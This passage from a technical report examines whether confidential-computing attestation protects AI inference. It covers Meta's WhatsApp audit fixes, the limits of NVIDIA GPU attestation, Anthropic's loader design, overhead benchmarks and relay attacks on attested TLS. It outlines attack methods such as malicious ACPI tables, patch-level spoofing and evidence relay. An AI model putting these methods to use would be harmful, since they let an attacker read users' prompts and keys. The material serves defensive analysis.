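**ACPI tables.** A hypervisor describes a virtual machine's hardware to the guest in ACPI tables, which the launch digest does not cover because they are not part of the guest's initial memory. The tables can contain small programs that the guest's operating system runs as it sets up each device, and these programs can read and write memory. Hess and colleagues wrote a table for a fake device with a program that wrote the value DEADBEEF to a chosen memory address. After the machine had started, they found the value there, and the launch digest had not changed. An attacker could use the same method to read messages or encryption keys.

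To fix this, Meta replaced the virtual firmware with a modified version of stage0, a minimal bootloader from Google's Project Oak. The launch digest now covers the expected hash of the tables, and the bootloader checks the tables it receives against that hash.

**Patch levels.** AMD fixes security flaws in its chip firmware by releasing new versions, so a client should refuse chips running old ones. A client can learn the version from the attestation report or from AMD's certificate for the key that signed the report. WhatsApp checked only the report, where the firmware itself fills in the version number.

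Suppose a chip runs firmware at level 1, which has a known flaw, and the client requires level 4. An attacker who exploits the flaw can make the firmware write a 4 in the report, but can't produce the level 4 signing key, because firmware can derive keys only for its own level and lower ones. The report is therefore signed with the level 1 key, and AMD's certificate for that key lists level 1. WhatsApp now compares the level in the report with the level in the certificate for all four firmware components, and enforces minimum levels written into the app.

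**Freshness.** The report contained a hash of the server's public key but no value chosen by the client, so an attacker who extracted the matching private key from one virtual machine could reuse it and the old report indefinitely. The attacker did not need one of Meta's machines, because WhatsApp accepted any genuine AMD chip. Hess and colleagues describe a scenario in which engineers buy an ordinary AMD processor, run Meta's real software on it, extract the key through a physical attack and use it to intercept traffic inside Meta's network. Meta now includes in the report a random number from each client's connection request, and the app rejects a report with the wrong number.

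### What Meta left open

Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. Trail of Bits writes in its introduction that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but two of the four partly resolved issues are high-severity. The first is that the system accepted any genuine AMD chip. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an external log, which lets auditors look for unauthorised chips, but Meta does not fully establish where a chip came from or whether someone has tampered with it. The second is that outsiders cannot rebuild the virtual machine images from source code to confirm what they contain. Meta has automated its builds and says it is working on the rest.

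The other partially fixed issues are of informational severity. The virtualisation software did not yet support some of the AMD protections that the auditors wanted clients to require. Meta also kept an older version of the encryption library OpenSSL, because the newest version was much slower and Meta saw no practical way to exploit the older one's known flaws.

The remaining eight issues are of low or informational severity, and Meta gave a reason for leaving each one.

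| Unresolved issue | Meta's reason |
|---|---|
| Attackers could target users by region | Timing attacks become harder as use grows, and changes are planned |
| The app could log sensitive data | Code review and data minimisation reduce the risk |
| Logged attributes could help single out users | No evidence that these logs break anonymity |
| A future quantum computer could decrypt recorded traffic | Work on new encryption is under way, and anonymity makes the attack unlikely |
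| The length of a reply shows through the encryption | A sophisticated attack would reveal very little |
| Digests of weights and prompts leave out file names | These files cannot contain unmeasured code |
| Splitting text into tokens may leak it through the processor's cache | Meta will follow the research |
| The log of approved software depends on Cloudflare, which runs it | Cheating would take two companies |

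Meta's digest covers the contents of the files in alphabetical order of their names, but not the names themselves. An insider could therefore rename the files, without changing the digest, so that the model uses the prompt for short conversations on long ones. Meta's reason for leaving out the names holds for privacy, since a prompt cannot run code that steals messages, but not for stack-level integrity, because a different prompt produces different answers. The audit report's summary counts the issue as resolved, while its detailed review counts it as unresolved.

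### Implementation or design?

Trail of Bits concludes that the issues "weren't fundamental flaws in the TEE model" but gaps in implementation and deployment. The eight high-severity findings support this, since none called for a change to AMD's chips. Two involved unmeasured inputs, the environment file and the ACPI tables. Five were missing checks on the verifying side, covering the patch level, freshness, the chip's owner, the GPU's evidence and the log that a proof came from. The eighth concerned the build process.

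The conclusion is less reassuring given the number of inputs a guest must handle. The Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* describes the host as a new kind of attacker that controls the guest's communication with most of the hardware. Intel's security specification for Linux guests lists the channels, including processor identification, device configuration, input/output ports, shared memory and calls to the hypervisor. In the WhatsApp test machine, a single channel delivered 17 standard files from the hypervisor, such as the boot order and the ACPI tables, plus one the auditors had added.

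Intel (2022) found 5,198 places in a Linux kernel for TDX guests where code takes input from the host. They are spread over 198 functions that run as drivers start up. Even if developers secured 99.9 percent of them, about five would still be open to attack. The count is close to a worst case, since Intel appears to have built the kernel with every optional driver. A filter that admits only approved devices removes most of the exposure. Meta took a similar approach, allowing only listed input/output ports and loading few driver modules beyond those for the GPU.

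The ACPI problem shows how one design choice can cause the same fault in many products. In *BadAML*, presented at a security conference in 2025, Takekoshi and colleagues showed that a malicious cloud provider could use ACPI programs to run any code inside a confidential VM and still pass attestation. The attack does not depend on the operating system or processor brand. The same flaw affected Contrast, a product made specifically for confidential containers, according to a security advisory reproduced in Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution*. The flaw had been public since 2024.

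Takekoshi and colleagues propose restricting ACPI programs to unencrypted memory, which holds no secrets. According to the slides for *BadAML*, this makes each memory access by these programs 14.7 percent slower on Linux and 75.8 percent slower on Windows, but the accesses are few and mostly happen at boot. Privasys' *[PATCH] ACPI* (2026) proposes a similar restriction for Linux itself, so that each service would not have to find its own fix.

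Trail of Bits is right that each of these faults can be fixed in software. But the design of confidential VMs makes such faults likely. Their main advantage is that they run ordinary operating systems unchanged, and the programmers who wrote those systems assumed they could trust the firmware and hardware beneath them. A service that has passed an audit may well still have similar faults, especially if it has since changed its guest software.

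### The rest of the host

The evidence also leaves out most of the physical server. According to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), the trusted computing base outside the guest on Intel's machines consists of the processor, the TDX module and the code that loads it. This base excludes the management controller, network cards and disks, so a valid quote gives no information about their firmware.

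Leaving out the network cards is reasonable if the encrypted connection ends inside the confidential VM, because the cards then handle only encrypted data. The data's timing and size are still visible, which is why Meta lists the length of a reply among its open issues. Leaving out the disks assumes that the guest encrypts or hash-checks everything it stores there.

The management controller is harder to dismiss because it can replace the host firmware. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* describes a reference design in which that firmware has a role in memory encryption, the processor's TEE and the unit that limits which memory each device can reach. Excluding the firmware from the trusted computing base therefore assumes that the processor will detect or reject unsafe settings.

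That assumption has failed at least once. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD's chips (Tom's Hardware). A malicious host manipulates how the processor sets up memory routing during boot to gain full access to the memory of confidential VMs. It can also forge attestation reports. StackWarp, a separate flaw, lets a malicious host run code inside confidential VMs on five generations of AMD processors (The Hacker News, 2026). Careful programming of the guest cannot fix a flaw in the processor. The relying party can only require a higher minimum patch level, which helps once AMD has released a fix and only if the verifier reads the level from AMD's certificate.

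## What does an accelerator's attestation report cover?

The evidence from a confidential VM describes software on the host, but the accelerator does most of the computation for a response. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can sign their own attestation report, which covers the chip's identity, firmware and security settings. The report does not cover the kernels or weights that the host sends to the chip, so a relying party has to judge those from the host's evidence.

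### The software on the chip

A data-centre GPU contains several small processors besides its arithmetic units, and each runs its own firmware. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University pieced together how these processors work on NVIDIA's H100. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record the drivers' traffic with the chip, intercepted calls from the closed-source software, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

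| Code or data | How it reaches the chip | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware (VBIOS) | From flash memory on the card | Starts the GPU |
| Management firmware | The host's driver sends it when the GPU starts | Sets up the chip, manages its resources, takes commands from the driver |
| Kernels | NVIDIA's CUDA software copies them into GPU memory | Do the arithmetic |
| Launch records | CUDA software prepares one for each launch | Tell the chip which kernel to run, and how |
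| Weights and prompts | CUDA software copies them into GPU memory | Serve as the kernels' input |

The GPU System Processor runs the management firmware, which NVIDIA ships with the driver, so a driver update also changes code inside the chip. The Foundation Security Processor checks signatures while the GPU starts. A processor called SEC2 verifies and decrypts incoming data and clears memory after use. Copy engines move data in and out of the chip and encrypt outgoing data.

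### From reset to ready

Researchers proposed GPUs that protect data from the host machine before NVIDIA sold any. Graviton, a 2018 design, changed the GPU's command processor, the unit that receives work from the driver. According to Gu and colleagues, Graviton's designers could test it only in emulation because NVIDIA's hardware is proprietary. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, later brought the first commercial GPU with a confidential mode.

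A Hopper GPU goes through these steps before it accepts confidential work:

1. An administrator sets the confidential-mode bit in the card's permanent memory, and the mode takes effect at the next reset.
2. The security processor starts from read-only code. The driver in the confidential VM sends the management firmware, which runs only if it carries NVIDIA's signature.
3. The driver and the GPU open a session under SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating devices. The session gives both sides a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different channels and directions.
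4. A firewall in the chip cuts off the host's access to the protected part of GPU memory and to most control registers.
5. A verifier collects the GPU's certificates. NVIDIA fused a unique identity key into the chip during manufacture. That key certifies a second key, the attestation key, and a chain of certificates leads from there to NVIDIA's root. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, since a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has lost its validity.
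6. The verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a report signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 measurement records and identifies the driver and VBIOS versions.
7. The verifier downloads two signed files of reference values from NVIDIA, one for the driver version and one for the VBIOS version, and compares them with the report.
8. If everything matches, software in the confidential VM switches the GPU to its ready state, and the GPU accepts CUDA programs.

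The GPU derives the attestation key from a secret burned into its fuses and measurements of its firmware, much as AMD's processors derive their signing key. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a list of the results a verifier can return, includes a check that the firmware identifier in the key's certificate matches the one in the report. WhatsApp's client originally lacked the corresponding check for AMD's processors.

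The last step depends on the confidential VM, because the GPU does not check its own evidence. Altered software in the VM could skip the comparison and switch the GPU to ready anyway. A remote user therefore has to check the GPU's evidence directly, or check that the VM contains approved software that does so.

For a single GPU of the Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper, NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the attestation process and the resulting claims as identical to Hopper's. The hardware differs in how data can reach the GPU. A Hopper GPU cannot read the confidential VM's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data and places it in a shared staging area called a bounce buffer, from which the GPU fetches and decrypts it. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain that a Blackwell GPU can instead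 read the VM's memory over an encrypted link, provided that the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them support it. Gu and colleagues note that both generations still relied on bounce buffers with version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, and that Linux gained initial support for the encrypted link only in February 2026.

### What the report measures, and what it leaves to the host

NVIDIA's current list has 31 claims for each GPU. Most concern certificates, signatures and the files of reference values. One gives the result of comparing the measurements, and others give the hardware model, the driver and VBIOS versions, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. No claim covers a kernel, a model's weights or an inference engine.

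The list mentions a "driver" file of reference values, which is easy to misread as covering the kernel driver, the part of NVIDIA's driver that runs in the operating-system kernel. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes loading a modified version of the driver and finding that attestation still passed. The reply explains that the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and adds that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly."

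The GPU's report does not cover the driver, which negotiates the session keys. If an insider adds a few lines to the driver that copy those keys to memory the host can read, the host can decrypt the traffic. The report still matches every reference value because the GPU's firmware is unchanged. Only the host's evidence can reveal the change, and only if the measured image covers the driver file, for example through dm-verity.

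The host's evidence also covers the inference engine. In NVIDIA's reference design, the engine is part of the confidential VM's image, and the evidence lists that image's measurements separately from the GPU's claims.

Kernels reach the GPU through channels protected by the session keys. This protection shows that a kernel came from software holding the right keys, but the GPU has no list of approved kernels to check it against. If the kernel is a file in the measured image, the relying party can infer that approved software loaded an approved file and sent it over a protected channel. That inference is sound, but it depends on every step between the image and the chip.

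Attestation is weaker for kernels that the software compiles on the machine. Gu and colleagues, for example, compiled their test kernels into PTX, an intermediate code that NVIDIA's driver translates into instructions for the particular chip. A measured image can cover the PTX and the driver, but not the resulting instructions. A compiler bug like the one that affected Claude on Google's TPUs would leave all the measurements correct.

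| Item | Does the GPU's report measure it? | What a relying party has to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| VBIOS and management firmware | Yes | NVIDIA's reference values |
| Fuses and security settings | Yes, those that NVIDIA selected | NVIDIA's reference values and the verifier's policy |
| NVIDIA driver on the host | No, the report only identifies its version | Measurement of the VM's image |
| CUDA libraries and inference engine | No | Measurement of the VM's image |
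| Kernels stored as files | No | Measurement of the image, and the software that loads them |
| Kernels compiled on the machine | No | The measured compiler and its inputs |
| Weights | No | Host software that checks their digest or decrypts them |
| Driver state and GPU memory during use | No | The isolation of the VM and the GPU |

The GPU's report is therefore load-time evidence about a fairly small part of the inference stack. NVIDIA calls the values in it "runtime measurements" only to distinguish them from the reference values. They include selected registers that show whether the GPU configured its confidential mode correctly, because hashing all its registers and memory would be impractical. Measuring kernels as they run requires other methods.

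### Why outsiders find the firmware hard to assess

A matching report shows that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA approved. Outsiders can do little to check whether that firmware is secure, since NVIDIA publishes most of it only as compiled code and documents it sparsely. It is also unclear which processor on the chip handles attestation, because NVIDIA named the Foundation Security Processor in a talk but SEC2 in its patents. Gu and colleagues could not determine which is correct, though they consider the uncertainty harmless because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

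The researchers tested the firewall by reading all 4,194,304 positions in the H100's main register space. With confidential mode off, 7.94 percent returned a nonzero value. With it on, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned a nonzero value. NVIDIA has not publicly documented what each register does, so the researchers could not tell whether any of these openings is dangerous.

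They also examined six routes by which data passes between the confidential VM and the GPU. On the route that carries commands to the management processor, the driver encrypts each command but not the markers showing which command comes next. A malicious host could find these markers by scanning memory, then change them to reorder, repeat or skip commands. On another route, the time a transfer takes can reveal its size. On a third, which carries orders to erase GPU memory, the signal that the GPU has finished is unprotected, so a host could tamper with it. These findings show that control information is exposed, but they do not amount to a working attack that reads prompts or changes a model's answers. The researchers reported them to NVIDIA.

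The least certain result concerns transfers by CUDA software, which carry the weights, kernels and launch records and matter most for inference. NVIDIA has not published the software's source code. Gu and colleagues saw it obtain the expected encryption keys, but could only offer "reasoned speculation" about how it protects each kind of data. They tested a single H100, so their results provide little evidence about Blackwell or about several GPUs working together.

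The reference values are no easier to interpret, because those for GPUs have generic names such as "Measurement_1", and readers cannot tell from these which firmware or setting each one covers. NVIDIA does publish such details for some other products. For the ConnectX-8 network adapter, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* specifies, for example, that one measurement is a hash of a security processor's firmware and another is a hash of the server maker's configuration. Similar tables for GPUs would let outsiders see which parts of the chip the report leaves out.

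Without such details, a failed check is also hard to diagnose. Some Hopper GPUs failed attestation after a legitimate repair that permanently switched off faulty memory channels. The repair changed the chip's measurements, and NVIDIA says drivers before version 550.127.05 did not recognise the new values as valid. A customer who saw the mismatch could not independently tell a repaired GPU from a compromised one.

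NVIDIA fills several of the roles that the IETF's architecture separates. It endorses the hardware, signs the firmware, supplies the reference values and usually runs the verifier. According to Intel (2026), even Intel's attestation service checks only the processor's evidence and by default forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. Customers can use a local verifier instead, but it still gets its reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA. This arrangement protects users from a cloud provider that alters the firmware, but not from flawed or malicious firmware that NVIDIA signs and publishes matching reference values for.

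### Several GPUs working together

Large models need more memory than one GPU has, so operators split them across several. The GPUs exchange intermediate results through NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection, and switches called NVSwitches. Someone who can read that traffic can see data derived from users' prompts, even if each GPU has passed attestation.

Hopper's early software allowed only one GPU in each confidential VM. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe mode, which places eight GPUs and four switches in one confidential VM and includes the switches in attestation. This mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to keep performance high. The hypervisor has no access to that traffic, but an attacker who can physically tap the links or compromise a switch may be able to read or change it. Blackwell can also encrypt NVLink traffic, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA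 Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports measurements from a server with that encryption in use.

A verifier has to appraise a separate report from every GPU. Intel's service accepts up to eight reports in one request and returns an overall result and details for each GPU. The client software on the host decides which reports to send, so a verifier that receives seven valid reports cannot tell from them alone whether an eighth GPU is handling part of the model. The relying party therefore needs to know how many GPUs to expect, or to have evidence that the client collects a report from all of them.

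The GPU reports also leave out other chips in the server. NVIDIA provides separate reference measurements for the management controller, the CPU's boot firmware, the NVSwitches and a programmable chip, each of which has its own root of trust. In that scheme, the management controller collects the measurements, and a remote user who receives only the CPU's and GPUs' evidence does not see them.

### TPUs, Trainium and AMD's accelerators

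Among the main AI accelerators, NVIDIA's have the best-documented confidential mode. In May 2026, Red Hat (2026) described it as available on Hopper and Blackwell, with support on Rubin, the next generation, to come. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 reports learning at an industry workshop in October 2025 that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. That account is secondhand, and Google may have added support since.

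It is unclear whether Amazon's Trainium or AMD's AI accelerators can produce a report comparable to NVIDIA's. AMD's SEV-SNP technology attests to confidential VMs on its CPUs, and its SEV-TIO extension lets those VMs admit outside devices, but neither shows that an AMD accelerator can attest to its own firmware. A customer can settle the question for any accelerator by asking for the device's certificate chain and for reference values to compare with its report.

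The differences matter to a company such as Anthropic, which serves the same model on Trainium, NVIDIA GPUs and TPUs. A user may have strong evidence about one of these stacks but much weaker evidence about another, and may not know which one handled a request.

### Letting a trusted host stand in for the accelerator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between accelerators with native support for confidential computing and accelerators that the operator attaches to a TEE on the CPU. In the second arrangement, the hardware or the hypervisor ensures that only the TEE can reach the accelerator. The accelerator signs nothing, so the relying party depends on evidence about the host software that controls the accelerator. They warn that this approach "is not airtight", because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted and some side-channel attacks remain possible. The accelerator still needs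 memory isolation and a way to disable debugging.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes how the company was exploring this approach in 2025. Most of the inference server runs as untrusted software, which engineers can change often. A small program called the loader runs in a separate virtual machine and is the only software that handles decrypted data. A request goes through these steps:

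1. The API server, which has its own protections, decrypts the user's prompt, turns it into tokens and encrypts it again.
2. The untrusted inference server receives the encrypted request and passes it to the loader.
3. The loader decrypts the data and sends it to the accelerator.
4. The loader encrypts the result and returns it through the inference server.

The loader looks like an accelerator to the inference server. It runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code. A TPM measures the loader's virtual machine as it starts, and a key server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements match the expected values.

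This design covers more than NVIDIA's report in one respect, because the loader checks a signature on every program before the accelerator runs it. But as with secure boot, an outdated program would still pass unless the loader also enforces a minimum version. The loader also cannot prove anything about the accelerator's firmware. If that firmware were compromised, it could copy the decrypted weights while the TPM's measurements remained correct.

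The design also aims to protect confidentiality rather than the integrity of the whole stack. Anthropic intends that changes on the untrusted side cannot expose data. But the untrusted server still decides which calls to make, so altered software there might run a different signed program or skip a step, changing the answer without reading the prompt.

A user has to trust more parties than they would with a confidential GPU. Anthropic wrote that the features for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, and that it would meanwhile rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre. It described the paper as early research, so it is not evidence of what protects Claude today. Anthropic also urged chip designers to build a root of trust into their accelerators, which would mean users have to trust less of the host.

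### What the protection costs

NVIDIA says that attestation at startup adds no delay to individual requests. The overhead during operation comes mainly from encrypting data and commands as they move between chips. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues compared protected and unprotected inference on Intel processors and H100 GPUs. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid made the same kind of comparison on one server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs and Intel TDX, changing only the confidential-computing settings between runs.

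| Source | Hardware | Model and workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor, TDX | Llama 2 7B, 1,024 input and 128 output tokens | 5.5 to 10.7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Two Intel processors, TDX | Llama 2 | 12 to 24% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4 to 8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang | 35 to 39% |
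| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Serving with patched SGLang and full CUDA graphs | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, mostly generating text | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, mostly generating text | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10 to 13% |

The two studies are not directly comparable. Chrapek and colleagues measured TDX against a machine without virtualisation, so their figures include the overhead of virtualisation itself. TDX on one processor added 3 to 7 percent overhead compared with an ordinary virtual machine.

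The largest losses on Blackwell came from how the software used the GPU. Confidential mode raised the time the host took to launch a kernel from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, because each launch went through an encrypted command channel. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates one step of text generation, with about 181 launches. Confidential mode raised its time from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. Slower launches account for about 2,200 of the additional 3,714 microseconds, so other operations must also have slowed down. When the program bundled the whole step into a CUDA graph, which the host submits as a single piece of work, the time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds.

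With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink traffic adds overhead that bundling cannot remove. This overhead is highest when the GPUs spend much of their time exchanging data, as in training. Loading a model also takes longer, since each GPU receives encrypted data at about 10 gigabytes per second, so 140 gigabytes of weights take about 14 seconds to reach a single B200.

Running a model on the CPU avoids the accelerator's firmware. Chrapek and colleagues argue that this can be cheaper or more secure than a confidential GPU for some workloads. CPUs do not suit large models well, however. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not fit in the memory attached to one processor, and on two processors it took longer than the 200 milliseconds per token that the researchers considered acceptable.

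Confidential mode can also affect which kernels run. To prevent timing leaks, it restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers, and Asad and Grunseid found that a standard timing function could return negative values. Some software times several versions of a kernel and picks the fastest, so it may choose a different one in confidential mode. Different kernels can round numbers differently, so evaluators have a reason to test a model in the same mode the operator will use to serve it.

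## Does the evidence come from the machine that answers?

Evidence is a signed file, and anyone who gets a copy can present it. A server that would fail a check can forward the verifier's challenge to a machine that passes and return the answer as its own. The signature is valid and the nonce is fresh, but the user's prompt goes to the server that would have failed. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned of such relay attacks.

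The defence is called binding. It uses a cryptographic link to show that pieces of evidence, a connection and a response belong to the same machine and session. An inference service has to bind the CPU's evidence to the GPU's, and bind that evidence to the encrypted connection and to each response.

### From the CPU's evidence to the GPU's

Composite attestation combines evidence from several devices into one statement about a machine. Suppose an operator owns two machines. Machine A runs an approved confidential VM, but its GPU has confidential mode switched off. Machine B has a GPU that would pass attestation. A verifier sends separate challenges for the CPU and the GPU, and the operator forwards the first to A's CPU and the second to B's GPU. Both reports pass, and the prompt goes to machine A, whose GPU is not in confidential mode.

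A verifier can instead derive one challenge from the other. Prem, a company that offers confidential inference, uses a GPU challenge that ties the GPU's evidence to the CPU's report. With small numbers in place of real hashes, such a check works like this:

1. The verifier sends 7391 to the confidential VM.
2. Software in the VM puts 7391 into the part of the CPU report reserved for the caller's data. The CPU signs the report, R, which also contains the VM's measurements.
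3. The software hashes the report, gets H(R) = 52, and sends 52 to the GPU as its challenge.
4. The GPU signs a report containing 52 and its firmware measurements.
5. The verifier checks both signatures, finds 7391 in R, hashes R and looks for the result in the GPU's report.

The CPU's signature proves that a genuine processor signed a report on a VM with these measurements after the verifier chose 7391. The GPU's signature proves that a genuine GPU responded to a request from someone who had R or its hash. The operator can no longer combine a GPU report from one check with a CPU report from another. An auditor can confirm the match months later from the stored reports alone.

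Neither signature proves that the two chips are in the same machine, because the number 52 is not secret. On Intel's processors, a program on the host signs the quote, so the operator can copy the quote, hash it and send the result, 52, to B's GPU. Only the approved software in the VM can rule this out, by checking the GPU it has opened a session with. An attacker who can forge the CPU's report can avoid that check and add a GPU report from another machine.

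When a model runs on several GPUs, Prem's verifier rejects a set in which the same GPU appears twice. It also requires the set to match the overall result that NVIDIA signed. Prem warns in its documentation that attestation does not prove every detail of how its servers schedule requests and balance load.

### From the evidence to the connection

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts most web traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which client and server exchange key shares and compute a common secret from them. The server then sends a certificate, which links its name to a public key, and signs the handshake with the matching private key. The two sides use the common secret and the handshake messages to derive the keys that encrypt application data, such as prompts and answers.

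Attested TLS adds evidence to this exchange. *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes the version they developed for Cocos AI, their confidential-computing platform. The client sends 64 random bytes in the field normally used for the server's name. The server creates a new key pair and computes SHA3-512(public key || random bytes). The 64-byte hash exactly fills the report's field for the caller's data. The processor signs the report, and the server sends it inside its certificate. The client recomputes the hash and compares the measurements with its policy.

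Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several co-authors found two separate attacks on such designs, called diversion and relay.

In a **diversion** attack, the attacker redirects the client to a machine with the wrong owner. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) traces the attack to designs that send evidence in place of the ordinary certificate. The client then learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. According to the IETF working draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), the attacker must control the network and have the attestation key of any one genuine machine in the world. With that key, the attacker can sign false evidence for their own machine.

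One remedy is to put a unique hardware identifier in the evidence, if the client knows which identifiers to accept. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proving which organisation the machine belongs to. WhatsApp's client originally had neither safeguard, since it accepted any genuine AMD chip.

A **relay attack** makes the client accept evidence that a genuine machine produced for a different connection. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) examined seven ways of binding evidence to a connection during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that none of the seven stopped relay attacks.

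| What the report's data field contains | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce, part of every handshake | Meta's service, as listed in July 2026 |
| A separate nonce for attestation | No product listed |
| The early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | No product listed |
| The server's public key | No product listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product listed |
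| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | A draft IETF standard |

### What the relay attacker must already have

When the report contains only the client's TLS nonce, an attacker can pass off a genuine machine's evidence as its own without stealing a key. The attacker answers the client's connection request, opens a second connection to a genuine machine and sends it the client's nonce. The genuine machine returns fresh evidence containing that nonce, and the attacker passes it to the client. A client nonce like the one Meta added after the WhatsApp audit prevents the reuse of old reports, but it does not stop this attack because the relayed report is new.

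When the report also contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key to sign the handshake with the client. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), an IETF working draft, assumes that this key can leak. It lists possible causes such as faulty software, a copied VM that repeats its random numbers, and weak hardware randomness. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for example, could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. A leak through the processor is also realistic. *SKYFALL*, an attack on AMD processors, lets privileged host software extract protected data from a confidential VM.

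Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding but stress that "if the private key never leaves the TEE, our protocol is secure." They are right about the relay that the researchers first reported to them. Cocos AI also creates a new key for every connection, so an attacker has to extract it before the handshake ends. An attacker who can do that might also be able to read the prompts from the same memory. Relay adds more risk for services that keep a key for a long time or load it from outside the VM, because one leak then exposes many connections.

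The flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 on 26 March 2026, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Its entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected. The working draft compares the 7.5 with the 5.9 given to Fabricked, the attack on AMD's memory routing, and calls attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is misleading because a relay attack on Cocos AI requires a leaked key, and attacks such as Fabricked are one way to get that key.

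In August 2026 Cocos AI published two further advisories, both more serious than the earlier ones, with a severity of 9.1 each. One described a client that could accept AMD evidence with an empty data field, so the evidence was not bound to anything.

### How vendors and the IETF responded

Several projects have abandoned designs that perform attestation during the handshake. The Consortium's prototype was archived on 22 July 2026, and the draft standard was withdrawn the next day. Privasys, another vendor, moved to attestation after the handshake in early September. In their September draft, Sardar and colleagues still classify Contrast and Meta's service as vulnerable.

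Cocos AI planned to include a value tied to the handshake in the server's signature. This would bind the evidence to the keys that protect part of the handshake, but not to the keys that encrypt application data. The evidence cannot contain a value derived from the application data keys because those keys depend on every handshake message up to the server's last one, including the certificate that carries the evidence.

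Attestation after the handshake avoids this circularity. In a simple version, both ends derive a number from the finished connection, and the server includes it in its evidence. A relay attacker has two connections, one to the client and one to the genuine machine. If the first gives 31 and the second gives 58, the genuine machine's evidence contains 58. The client derived 31, so it rejects the evidence, even if the attacker has stolen the server's private key.

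In *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026) propose a standard of this type. Four of them also worked on the withdrawn draft. The case for the proposed standard is good but incomplete, since Sardar and colleagues claim only that post-handshake attestation "may prevent relay attacks".

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) responds on behalf of Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software. He argues that the flaw lies in one protocol design and that the hardware and remote attestation remain sound. He recommends attesting each TEE first, giving a shared secret only to those that pass, and using that secret to build the connection. This moves the binding problem to the delivery of the secret. The sender has to encrypt the secret with a key that the evidence covers, and an attacker who has stolen the matching private key can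 still decrypt it.

The IETF has a working group on the subject, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT). Its charter rules out changing existing TLS messages or how TLS derives keys, which leaves little room to repair attestation inside the handshake. At the *SEAT Working Group meeting* in March 2026, only 7 of the 26 people who answered a poll had read the latest draft of the in-handshake method.

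Supporters of that method say it avoids an extra exchange of messages. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) includes measurements, reported by Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems, that weaken this argument. Connecting to a neighbouring machine took less than 2 milliseconds. Setting up TLS and producing the evidence took a median of 140 milliseconds on AMD's SEV-SNP and 1,020 on Intel's TDX, and checking the Intel evidence took another 340. Another participant, Yaroslav Rosomakho, pointed out that the extra exchange takes longer between continents.

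The main objection to attesting after the handshake is that the connection already works before anyone has checked the evidence. At IETF's *SEAT* meeting in November 2025, Paul Wouters asked how to stop an application from using the connection too early. Rosomakho suggested a separate gate that holds back application data until attestation succeeds. Gu, Chen and colleagues built such a gate, TLSLatch, described in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026). It attests that the server's key share came from inside the protected VM, and it needs no changes to the application or its TLS library.

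### From the evidence to one response

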